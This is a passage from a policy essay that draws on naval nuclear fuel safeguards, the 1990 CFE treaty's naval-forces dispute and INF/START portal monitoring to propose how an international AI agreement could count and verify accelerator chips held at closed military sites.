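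The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported on both countries in November 2024, in two papers with the same main title. According to the one on Brazil, the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil submitted a proposal in May 2022 and explained which technology and information it considered sensitive. The IAEA replied that autumn with possible safeguards measures designed to protect those secrets. The discussions have focused on a prototype reactor that Brazil is building on land, which will use naval fuel before any submarine does. All the Brazilian plants that will produce the fuel are already under IAEA and ABACC safeguards, so inspectors can follow the uranium until it enters the naval programme.

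Inspectors have been visiting the prototype during construction to compare the building with the design information Brazil has supplied. In September 2024 they tested a procedure for doing this without seeing sensitive parts. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly visit an empty military data hall before any classified machines arrived and record its floor space, cooling and electrical supply. They could then estimate how many accelerators the hall could run, and satellite images might later reveal a new substation or cooling plant.

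Shimizu (2025), speaking for Japan in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, said that Brazil and the IAEA had accelerated their technical discussions, then in their fourth year. There is still time to finish them before Brazil's first nuclear submarine is ready. Petrov (2026) reported in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the submarine is 13 years late and that the navy wants another $194 million a year.

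Australia does not plan to produce its own submarine fuel. According to Rauf, it is to acquire eight submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States. The first will be American Virginia-class boats, from the early 2030s. Their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, enriched to at least 93%, and never need refuelling. For the submarines Australia builds itself, its partners will supply complete, welded power units with the fuel already inside.

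*Naval nuclear propulsion* (IAEA, 2024), Grossi's other paper, lists what Australia and the IAEA have to settle. They are discussing advance notification, reporting and verification before any material enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts, and when safeguards apply again. The discussions also cover material balance areas for the new facilities and access to relevant places while the arrangement is in force. Inspectors have already visited the planned construction site and the naval base that will maintain the submarines, and have collected environmental samples.

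In 2025 the Australian mission to the UN in Vienna told the IAEA's member states that the three AUKUS partners' agreement, in force since that January, allows the fuel to be transferred to Australia only once Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA. The arrangement was still unfinished on 10 September 2026. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the British diplomat Sonia Farrey told the Board that it would see the text once Australia and the IAEA's staff had agreed on it.

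South Korea announced similar ambitions for nuclear submarines in late 2025. In November 2026, Grossi welcomed its commitment to its non-proliferation obligations (The Korea Herald, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026). Rauf is more concerned, because the IAEA found in 2004 that South Korea had failed to report years of experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation.

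### China's objections to the Australian plan

Chinese diplomats have criticized the Australian plan at the IAEA since 2021. They argue that two nuclear-armed states would be giving tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, which they consider contrary to the purpose of the NPT. They also object to the IAEA's staff and Australia negotiating the terms privately, and want all member states to take part.

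Farrey replied that the NPT permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment, provided the uranium is not for weapons and the parties meet their safeguards obligations. The treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors, and the IAEA's statute lets it negotiate with individual members in confidence. She called the suggestion that the Board would be bypassed "categorically false" and said China kept raising the subject for political reasons. The Australian mission has added that nobody could use the fuel in a weapon without chemically processing it in facilities that Australia does not have and has promised not to build.

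The AUKUS states seem to have the better legal case, because Paragraph 14 does not limit enrichment or require the material to be produced domestically. China's complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Grossi will send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board may reject it, and until then other governments have to rely on general assurances. Rauf complains that after more than four years there was little evidence that the Board or the member states clearly understood the reactors, the fuel or the technical details of safeguards. He makes a similar complaint about the talks with Brazil.

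The AUKUS states have also changed their position on whether they are setting a precedent. According to Rauf, they first claimed to be setting the highest non-proliferation standard for everyone, but after China and others objected, they said they were defining a standard only for their own programme. By September 2025 the Australian mission was telling member states that the partners were "not seeking to establish a model arrangement for others". Later negotiators will probably treat the arrangement as a model anyway. In a November 2025 article for InDepthNews, Rauf named Japan and South Korea as potential followers, and South Korea would have little reason to accept stricter terms than Australia got.

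The first exclusion negotiated under an AI agreement will raise the same problem. If two parties privately settle the terms for one closed site, the others will learn what they have conceded only when they ask for the same treatment or discover that a rival has it. It would be safer to put the standard terms in the agreement itself and keep only each site's technical details confidential.

### How much checking can continue

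John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for two decades, argues that the IAEA does not have to stay away from the fuel entirely, although the phrase "non-application of safeguards" suggests that it does. In *Can Verification Measures Apply to Nuclear Material in Non-Proscribed Military Use* (2021), he reviews the legal texts and finds no such prohibition.

Carlson argues that the IAEA's statute does not bar inspectors from a warship. The statute requires the IAEA to ensure that its assistance does not further any military purpose, but Carlson says that inspection is not assistance. He adds that inspection does not put the material under the IAEA's "supervision or control", since the IAEA can only report a violation and cannot order a state to do anything. Another clause allows the IAEA to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request, with no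 exception for military ones.

Carlson reads paragraph 14 in the same way. It suspends "the safeguards provided for in the Agreement", which leaves the state and the IAEA free to agree on other measures. A state that wanted to keep inspectors out would stress the word "only" in the same paragraph, which says the arrangement "shall only relate to" timing, procedures, reporting "etc." But Carlson points out that the negotiators worried about creating a loophole and wanted to restrict the exception as far as possible. He concludes that the Board should refuse the arrangement if a state insists on the bare minimum and the IAEA can show that this is inadequate.

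This reading is persuasive, but it makes further checking possible, not compulsory. Australia has so far volunteered a fair amount. It told the IAEA that additional verification measures would apply to its submarine programme, possibly including enhanced transparency and access. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement by the three partners that the Australian mission published after the Board's November 2025 meeting, says the IAEA would still be able to confirm that nobody had diverted declared material. A government with worse relations with the IAEA could decline to offer any of this, and the outcome would then depend on how the Board interpreted one word. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by listing the checks that continue after accelerators enter a closed site, even if the list is short.

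### Following the fuel without seeing its design

Sébastien Philippe, an engineer who studies nuclear verification, has explored how those continuing checks might work for submarines. In *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2014), he argued that inspectors could keep track of naval fuel without learning its design. In general, inspectors would measure the uranium while it isn't secret, then keep it in view or under seal once it is.

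Uranium arrives at a fuel factory as ordinary metal or oxide, which inspectors can weigh and sample. Secrecy begins when the factory shapes it into fuel. Inspectors can stay out of that part of the factory and measure the material that enters and the waste and finished fuel that leave. They would measure the finished fuel with a detector behind an "information barrier", which hides the detailed measurement and displays only whether the item matches its declaration. They would then seal the fuel in its container and follow it to the shipyard. After the navy had loaded the fuel, they would check that the container was empty and seal the reactor.

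From then on, the reactor itself makes it harder to remove fuel secretly. Opening one generally means docking the submarine, cutting through the hull and lifting out heavy, intensely radioactive parts, which takes months and might be visible in satellite images. Inspectors could check the seals when the submarine came in for maintenance, without needing to know where it had been.

The weakness of an information barrier is that both sides have to trust the same device. The host worries that it stores secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe and three colleagues demonstrated a method that avoids this problem by never recording the secret.

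It works by sending neutrons through an object towards a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would let through 3,000 counts at one position. The host, who knows this, secretly preloads that detector with 7,000 counts, and preloads the others so that the total for a genuine warhead is always about 10,000. The inspector sees 10,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the shape inside. If someone has removed part of the material, more neutrons get through, and one detector might read 10,600. Random variation at this level is about 100 counts, so the excess would stand out.

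The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a second object that both sides accept as genuine and randomly chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. A set loaded to suit the fake would then have an even chance of being used on the genuine object, which would expose the cheating. Philippe's team tested the technique on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes and could tell when someone had changed the pattern.

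Adapting this method to submarine fuel would take work, because it needs a reference item that everyone trusts and would be much easier to use on separate fuel elements than on a finished reactor full of steel. For Australia, measuring separate elements would have to happen in American or British factories before the power units were welded shut. Neither country has to admit inspectors to its naval fuel plants, and both would probably refuse. Inspectors in Australia could then only count the sealed units and rely on the suppliers' documents for what they contain.

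Accelerators do not need neutron measurements, since inspectors can verify a powered chip's identity using its cryptographic key. But inspectors could still check accelerators before they become secret, as with nuclear material, by testing them at the inspected data centre, sealing them in their racks and recording the seals. If the racks later came back with the seals intact, inspectors would know that nobody had removed or swapped any accelerators. The seals would hinder a military that wanted to repair or rearrange its machines, and it might reasonably ask for an exception for racks that need maintenance.

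### What a reported total is worth

Under paragraph 14, the IAEA would receive a figure for all the nuclear material outside safeguards, but it might have no right to count that material. If Australia had eight submarines, each with 500 kg of uranium in its reactor, it would report 4,000 kg, or about 150 significant quantities at this enrichment. If someone secretly opened one reactor and removed the fuel, Australia could go on reporting 4,000 kg, and the figures would still add up.

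The figure would still have some value, because the United States and Britain would know how many power units they had delivered, and Australia could not report a false total without their help or silence. This is fairly reassuring to a country that trusts at least one of the three, but less so to China, which regards them as a single bloc. A rival would likewise find an accelerator supplier's records more convincing if the supplier were in a country with no stake in the buyer's military plans.

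A government can also get its own total wrong without lying. The US Department of Energy's plutonium accounts, published in 1996, contained 2.8 tonnes of "inventory differences", plutonium that was in the books but not in the measured stock. That is enough for 350 bombs at 8 kg each, though much of it was probably measurement error or plutonium stuck in pipes. A British audit in 2000 found about 0.3 tonnes more plutonium in the weapons stock than the records accounted for. Neither government was under inspection, and both had good reason to want an accurate total. A rival could be stricter about discrepancies in a declared total of accelerators, since an honest military can count those exactly.

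Reporting a total commits a government to it even if nobody can check it, because officials have to produce a new figure every year that is consistent with the last one, with known deliveries and with any material that comes back. A false figure becomes harder to maintain as more people have to know about it. South Africa made a single declaration, in 1991, and inspectors could test it against 15 years of factory records because the government opened the sites. If a site is closed, inspectors can't test the reported figures until the material comes out.

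A new Virginia-class submarine's reactor is supposed to last about 33 years, so inspectors might not be able to check a fuel figure that Australia reports in the 2030s against a physical count until the 2060s. Data centres replace accelerators much sooner. If an agreement required militaries to return retired accelerators to an inspected site to be identified and destroyed, inspectors could compare each batch with the original transfer records. A military that had declared 10,000 accelerators and returned 9,900 after five or six years would then have to account for the other 100, while the people who had installed them were probably still in their jobs.

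## Tanks reassigned to uncounted forces under the 1990 conventional arms treaty

Accelerators can leave an inspected inventory through a change of network or owner, as Venado's did at Los Alamos. In 1990 the Soviet Union tried to do the same with tanks by reassigning them to forces it said a major European arms control treaty didn't count, and the resulting dispute held up the treaty for almost seven months.

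The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. The treaty is now largely defunct. Russia withdrew in 2023, and the entry *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists suspensions by other members, including Belgium in November 2023 and Belarus in 2024.

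### What the treaty counted

The treaty limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Each had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to reach these limits. No country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total, and the Soviet Union's limit for tanks was 13,150.

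The treaty defined battle tanks by their physical features, regardless of who owned them. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), which reproduces the text, essentially defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm.

Article III counted everything in the five categories within the area, except equipment that was:

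- in manufacture, including the maker's own tests
- in use only for research and development
- part of a historical collection
- out of service and awaiting disposal
- awaiting export, or refurbishment for export
- in the hands of internal security forces, if it was an armoured combat vehicle or a multi-purpose attack helicopter
- in transit through the area for no more than seven days

A state could use these exceptions only in line with its normal practices. The US government's legal analysis, *Article III*, gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research before the treaty and then claimed an exemption for 500. Other members could reject that claim, and the state would have to prove its case. Some exceptions were also capped. Internal security forces could keep up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles outside the limits, and any beyond that counted toward them.

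The list does not mention naval forces. A separate declaration excluded land-based naval aircraft, up to 430 for each alliance and 400 for any one country. According to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate report on the treaty, this cap was meant to stop the Soviet Union from relabelling air force planes as naval ones. So the negotiators had foreseen relabelling but wrote a specific safeguard only for aircraft.

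### The naval infantry dispute

The governments exchanged data on their forces the day before they signed the treaty. The Soviet data showed that the high command had put three motor rifle divisions, which are ordinary army formations, under the navy. The high command had also created a new naval branch, the coastal defence forces. The Soviet Union did not count the equipment of its naval infantry or coastal defence forces towards its limits. It also left out the equipment of several other organisations, including the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles.

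The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* puts the omissions at over 6,000 items. In February 1991 the Soviet Union accepted that some of them counted, such as tanks held by internal security forces, which left almost 5,500 in dispute. The table combines the numbers in the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) with the small civil defence holding.

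| Force | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 |

The Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces and so did not cover equipment that belonged to the navy. This had some basis, because the mandate for the negotiations had excluded naval forces. The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's own allies, replied that Article III covered all the listed equipment on land unless an exception applied. They seem to have had the better case, because a separate declaration on naval aircraft would have been unnecessary if naval ownership alone exempted an item from the count.

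Other governments could identify the reassigned divisions from the Soviet data, without spies. They also saw that the number of Soviet units open to routine inspection had dropped from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Soviet diplomats explained that many support units no longer had any equipment limited by the treaty. The drop mattered because the number of inspections each country had to accept was a percentage of its units open to inspection, starting at 20% for the first 120 days. A drop from 1,500 units to 1,000 would cut those first inspections from 300 to 200. An AI agreement that tied inspections to the number of declared data centres would have the same weakness, because each one that a state reclassified would reduce the number of inspections it had to accept.

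On 14 February 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate. Ratification stalled in the other signatory countries too. The Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told the British Parliament that Britain did not accept the Soviet claim (Hansard, 1991). The deadlock lasted until late May, when the chief of the Soviet general staff went to Washington with new proposals.

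### The settlement of June 1991

The Soviet Union kept its naval divisions but agreed to fit them within its limits. In a legally binding statement on 14 June, it promised that its total of 13,150 tanks would include those in the naval infantry and coastal defence forces. If those forces kept all 933 of their tanks, the rest of the Soviet military west of the Urals could have 12,217. The statement also capped each force's holdings at the numbers in the table.

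To make this room, the Soviet Union had to give up 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces on top of the cuts already required. It would destroy or convert half of most types inside the treaty area, including 467 tanks. It could move the other half east of the Urals, as long as it destroyed or converted an equal number there and left enough evidence for satellites to see.

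The settlement let the Soviet Union remove 753 of the armoured vehicles from the count without scrapping them. The Soviet Union only had to take out the seats on one side of these MT-LB personnel carriers and weld in ammunition racks. The treaty then classed them as "look-alikes", which were outside the limits.

The rocket forces' 1,701 personnel carriers also stayed outside the limits, on the grounds that they had an internal security function. In return, the Soviet Union accepted that number as a cap and promised not to give these forces any other type of equipment the treaty limited.

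Naval infantry and coastal defence units remained exempt from routine inspection. Other states could request a "challenge inspection". The Soviet Union had the right to refuse, but its negotiators conceded that systematic refusals would amount to rejecting its duty to allow effective verification.

Section VI, the most important clause for the future, provides that all equipment in the limited categories on land in the treaty area counts "irrespective of assignment", unless one of the agreed texts makes a specific exception. Neither side formally gave up its reading of Article III. In a July answer in Hansard (1991), Hogg said the agreement would ensure that the Soviet Union complied with the limits "in practice".

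There may have been a second round of relabelling. Stanislav Lunev, a former Soviet military intelligence colonel, claimed in 1995 in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* that Moscow had moved the disputed divisions to the interior ministry so that they would qualify as internal security forces. This is one man's account, and it fits the treaty badly because the internal security exception never covered tanks or artillery. The exception did cover personnel carriers, so a government would have had some reason to move those.

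### Equipment moved east of the Urals

The Soviet Union also moved equipment out of the treaty area. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) says that between January 1989 and the signing it withdrew 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals. That is 57,300 items, about ten times as many as in the dispute over naval and other forces. Counting equipment regardless of which force it was assigned to would not have brought these items under the limits, because the treaty limited only equipment in Europe.

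Hogg described the stockpile in March 1991 as "not illegal under the treaty" but potentially threatening. The Soviets moved some of the equipment because they were withdrawing from Eastern Europe, as Western governments wanted. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) concluded that the Soviet military had also wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. US officials had told the committee to expect the treaty to eliminate some 100,000 Soviet items, but the actual number was about 23,000.

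Other governments could check the Soviet explanation against earlier figures. The Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the area in July 1988 and declared 20,694 in November 1990, a fall of 20,886. Subtracting the 16,400 that went east leaves about 4,500, and Soviet diplomats said they had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000. The dates do not match exactly, and the reassigned naval tanks complicate the calculation, but the explanation roughly accounts for the fall.

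American officials first put the discrepancy across all equipment at 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, US intelligence thought it was probably 2,000 to 3,000. A dissenting view printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report still put it at about 18,000. The last two estimates differ by a factor of at least six, even though tanks are large and often stand outdoors.

As part of the June settlement, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, including 6,000 tanks. It also promised not to store the withdrawn equipment in sets that could equip whole military units. These promises were political and not legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reported that Russia met the tank target only in 2003, after missing a second deadline in 2000.

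### A data hall that changes hands

A division can be reassigned without moving a single tank, so a guard at the barracks gate would see nothing to report. Accelerators in a data hall can be reassigned just as invisibly. Suppose an agreement limits a state to 500,000 accelerators, not counting its military's, and the state is at the limit. A cloud company then leases a hall with 20,000 accelerators to the defence ministry. The machines, technicians and power supply stay the same, but the state's counted stock falls to 480,000 on the day the lease begins. The state can then buy another 20,000 for civilian use.

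If accelerators counted regardless of assignment, the state would still be at 500,000 after the lease and would have to retire 20,000 before it could buy more. The ministry could still take over the hall, but the state would gain no room under its limit. Negotiators could also cap the excluded inventory, copying the caps on the naval forces. If that inventory were already full, the ministry could take over the hall only by returning 20,000 accelerators to inspected sites.

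Inspectors would still need to know about the lease in time to make a final count. A duty to report only shipments would not cover it, so the duty would also have to include changes of owner, operator, network and security classification. With advance notice and a right to that count, inspectors could add the 20,000 to their figure for the excluded inventory.

### Chips moved before the first declaration

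Limiting tanks only west of the Urals made some sense, because a tank moved east of them has to travel a long way back before it can threaten Germany. People can use accelerators over a network from another continent, so a geographic limit on them would make little sense. An AI agreement would have to count all of a state's accelerators, including those it keeps abroad. Countries outside the agreement would still be an obvious place to put them.

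Even with a worldwide limit, a state could move accelerators into closed sites before inspectors made their first count. The Soviet Union had almost two years to move its equipment. A few dozen lorries could move 10,000 accelerators in about a week, so a state could wait until the talks were nearly finished.

One remedy would be for each state to list the accelerators it held on a date before the talks began and say what had happened to each one since. The 1988 figures made roughly this possible for Soviet tanks, and serial numbers and sales records should make it work better for accelerators. A state that expected negotiations could still start hiding accelerators before that date, but it would not yet know what the agreement would say.

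Negotiators would also need a rule for accelerators in transit when the accounting begins. Richard Kerr, then acting director of the CIA, testified in July 1991 that some of the Soviet weapons being moved east had arrived about a month after the treaty was signed. The nuclear export rules suggest keeping the sender responsible until the recipient takes over.

### Counting chips wherever they are assigned

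Section VI looks well worth copying. It is one sentence long, it does not require anyone to define military use, and a state that wants an exception has to negotiate one openly. However, counting accelerators at closed sites means declaring how many there are. The Soviet Union agreed to report its naval units in as much detail as its army, but some governments would probably consider the number of accelerators in their intelligence agencies too secret to share.

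The compromise on the rocket forces offers a fallback. An agreement could exempt a fixed number of accelerators from the general limit, say 40,000 of listed models, and bar the closed sites from holding any others. The state would accept a maximum without having to reveal how many it actually had.

The "normal practices" test would be much less useful for accelerators. The Soviet Union had kept large numbers of tanks for decades, so a sudden jump in the number exempted would have looked odd. Military stocks of accelerators are growing from a low base, so a government could plausibly describe a tenfold increase as normal. Fixed caps, like the one on naval aircraft, would be safer.

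Definitions would also need care, as the 753 personnel carriers show. A state might switch off some of an accelerator's functions in software and declare it an ordinary graphics processor. Since someone could switch them on again, it would be reasonable to remove a chip from the count only after inspectors had seen a permanent physical change to it.

Even a well-drafted counting rule only determines which accelerators a state must declare. Verifying the declaration is harder for accelerators than it was for tanks, because satellites can photograph tanks in an open depot but not accelerators inside a building.

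## Portal monitoring at missile plants and its use for chips

Satellites cannot see missiles inside a factory either. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what came out of the gates, a practice called portal monitoring. It is the closest precedent for counting accelerators at a closed site without entering it. One big difference is that chip inspectors would mostly check what arrives rather than what leaves.

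### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. The plant in Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the second stage was 2.87 m long in the SS-20 and 3.07 m in the SS-25. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20 cm difference in the length of a stage inside a closed canister.

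In return, Soviet inspectors could watch a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the gates, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

The American compound at Votkinsk covered about 2.5 acres and stood 50 yards from the main exit, which had a road and a rail line. A duty officer and three inspectors worked each shift, and others walked the 4.7 km perimeter (Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*). At Magna, the plant's owner put a two-mile double fence around 185 acres of a working factory, and the US government built a single exit road for anything large enough to be a missile stage.

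The treaty's inspection protocol required the host to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile, or its longest stage, before it reached the gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light. If it was big enough and the host said it held no such missile, inspectors could look inside, and the host had to show that any large crate held something else. If the host said it held a permitted missile, inspectors could measure the canister, image its contents and, eight times a year, look inside an opened canister. The plant could have only two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

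The size threshold at Magna was based on the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 m long and 1.02 m in diameter, though the two sides later cut the length to 3.25 m. Some 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and most were presumably too small to need more than a glance. The Soviet inspectors measured vehicles with a striped pole. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk had an infrared scanner connected to a computer, and 28 television cameras compared with the Soviets' four.

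The eight openings a year would not have been enough on their own. If Votkinsk shipped 80 missiles a year (an assumed figure) and one was an SS-20 in the wrong canister, opening eight at random would give a 10% chance of finding it. With ten such missiles, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. The American government therefore wanted an X-ray machine that could check every railcar.

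The known costs were small by military standards. The United States paid a contractor $1.8 million to run the Votkinsk equipment and supply up to 23 of the 30 staff, including linguists and chefs. Ten cargo flights brought in supplies in January 1989. The Soviet inspectors' housing in Utah had a swimming pool and tennis court and cost $1.6 million, which the treaty required the Soviet side to pay. Life at Votkinsk sounds less comfortable. The compound's nurse, whose letter the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, also worked 12-hour shifts watching traffic. Staff had to request any trip outside a full day ahead, and the Soviets refused about half the time.

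START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, extended portal monitoring. *Continuous Portal Monitoring Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, records that INF monitoring ended in May 2001 but that Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START. They also monitored a plant at Pavlograd, Ukraine, for about five months in 1995. Russia had the right to a monitoring post at a second Utah plant, but that right lapsed in 2001 after the United States stopped making the missile assembled there.

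INF inspectors only had to recognise a type of missile, whereas START monitors also tracked individual missiles. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, the host gave at least 30 minutes' notice and stated in writing how many missiles of each type were leaving the plant. Monitors could then read a unique identifier on each mobile missile's canister. They could no longer X-ray declared missiles, but the host could still choose imaging to show that a container did not hold a missile.

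New START, the successor treaty, ended the permanent monitoring post at Votkinsk but kept the identifiers for mobile missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The two governments evidently thought they could track the missiles well enough without inspectors stationed at the factory.

### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, took 21 months to come into use. Soviet engineers had to build a hall and a rail spur for it, and Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum covering its use, and technicians installed the X-ray source in January. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and how the Americans would store images on magnetic tape.

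On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, saying they had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready. Both sides then agreed to put the railcar in a climate-controlled building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it continuously while the two governments argued.

On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the car was leaving and that others would follow without a scan. The American commander, Lt. Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that the Soviets had denied his government its treaty rights. He asked them to open the canister, and they did. Two more missiles left that day after being checked manually but not scanned.

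US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, called the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the memorandum. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

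The dispute arose even though the Soviets had accepted imaging in the treaty and signed detailed rules ten weeks earlier. The right to open a canister limited the damage, because the Americans could still check one of the three missiles. A chip agreement would need a similar fallback for when a scanner fails or the host objects to it. It should also state how long inspectors may hold a shipment, since a military is unlikely to leave its computers with a rival's inspectors for weeks.

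### A chip portal, step by step

In the earlier example, 10,000 accelerators leave an inspected data centre for a classified one in 139 racks, each holding up to 72. A portal procedure for this transfer could work as follows.

1. The state gives two weeks' notice, with the identifier and model of every accelerator. Nuclear exporters give the same notice, and START had its 30-minute version. Sending a list of thousands of identifiers would be new.
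2. Inspectors test the accelerators' cryptographic keys while the racks still have power, watch technicians disconnect them and seal each rack. The seals are standard nuclear practice, but no missile could prove its identity in this way.
3. The state moves the racks, and inspectors compare shipping papers with carrier tracking data and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend this for exported chips but warn that companies can forge documents. Inspectors could also travel with the load. Under START, two monitors accompanied any railcar that left the plant merely to turn round, and made sure that nobody unloaded it.
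4. At the closed site's gate, inspectors check 139 seals and rack numbers against the notice. They do not open the racks. START monitors read identifiers in much the same way, but only on items going out.
5. Both sides sign a receipt and keep an original, as they did with the monthly reports at Votkinsk. The registry then records 10,000 more accelerators in the excluded inventory.
6. Inspectors make the same checks on anything that leaves. This step has the best precedent, since the missile portals covered only exits. Inspectors would also have to power up returning accelerators to test their keys before a rival subtracted them from its ceiling.

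The gate check does little to tighten a rival's upper limit on the excluded inventory. Suppose 139 sealed racks leave the data centre and only 137 reach the base. The missing two could hold 144 accelerators, which the state probably still has. A cautious rival would add all 10,000 accelerators to the excluded inventory when they left the inspected site, regardless of how many reached the base. The receipt is evidence of where they went, which matters if the agreement caps individual sites or if a rival also wants a lower limit.

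### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

An H100 sold as a plug-in card measures about 27 by 11 by 4 cm and weighs about 1.2 kg. A Pershing II first stage has the volume of about 2,500 such cards. If 20 employees each carried one card into a base in a rucksack every working day, they would bring in 5,000 a year. The cards would need ordinary servers to run in, which an agreement limiting accelerators would probably not count.

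Without a useful size threshold, inspectors can't let most vehicles pass unchecked. If checking one load took half an hour, 450 vehicles a week would need 225 hours of work, more than the 168 hours in a week. A second lane would provide enough capacity at a plant as small as Magna's, but inspectors at a large base would also have to check food deliveries, building materials and the bags of thousands of people.

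The instruments used at missile plant gates would not help much to detect AI chips. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists infrared and magnetometric sensors, measuring rods and weight sensors. A hundred H100 cards weigh 120 kg, or 0.6% of a 20-tonne lorry load, and a metal detector can't distinguish a server from a toolbox. X-rays would show circuit boards, but a military base has plenty of those for other purposes.

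The treaty also changed the plants to make inspection easier, allowing one main gate and no aircraft. Few base commanders would agree to close an airfield. They might accept a fence around the data hall alone, as at Magna, where the monitored area was one part of a working factory. The count would then miss accelerators elsewhere on the base, as well as those at other closed sites. The INF portal covered only one Soviet plant, and monitoring under the treaty had ended 13 years before the United States accused Russia, in 2014, of testing a banned missile.

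Accelerators already inside are a bigger problem because they can be used there without ever passing the gate. Missiles have to leave the factory to reach a launcher, so if the Soviets had hidden 50 SS-20s inside Votkinsk before July 1988, inspectors would have had a chance to catch each one on its way out. Most proposals for guarding data centres avoid this problem by starting with an inspected count. For example, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors count the chips and then install cameras to ensure that they stay.

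Old stocks of chips could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, they expect that tracking new chips would still work but that searching for hidden ones would fail.

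A portal would be most useful at a hall that is not yet in use. Inspectors could search the finished building while it was empty and start watching its gate the same day, so the opening stock would be zero. Apart from what people smuggled in by hand, the hall's contents could then never exceed the recorded arrivals minus the verified departures. An old bunker full of unknown equipment would be unsuitable, but the halls that the US military wants to build under the AI Arsenal programme would be candidates if Washington were willing.

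### Military objections

Although soldiers would not want a rival's inspectors living outside a sensitive base, the Soviet Union let 30 Americans live 50 yards from a plant that made some of its most modern nuclear missiles. Escorts accompanied the Americans, and Soviet officials examined their equipment on arrival. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, takes such cases as evidence that governments can tolerate inspectors close to their secrets with enough precautions.

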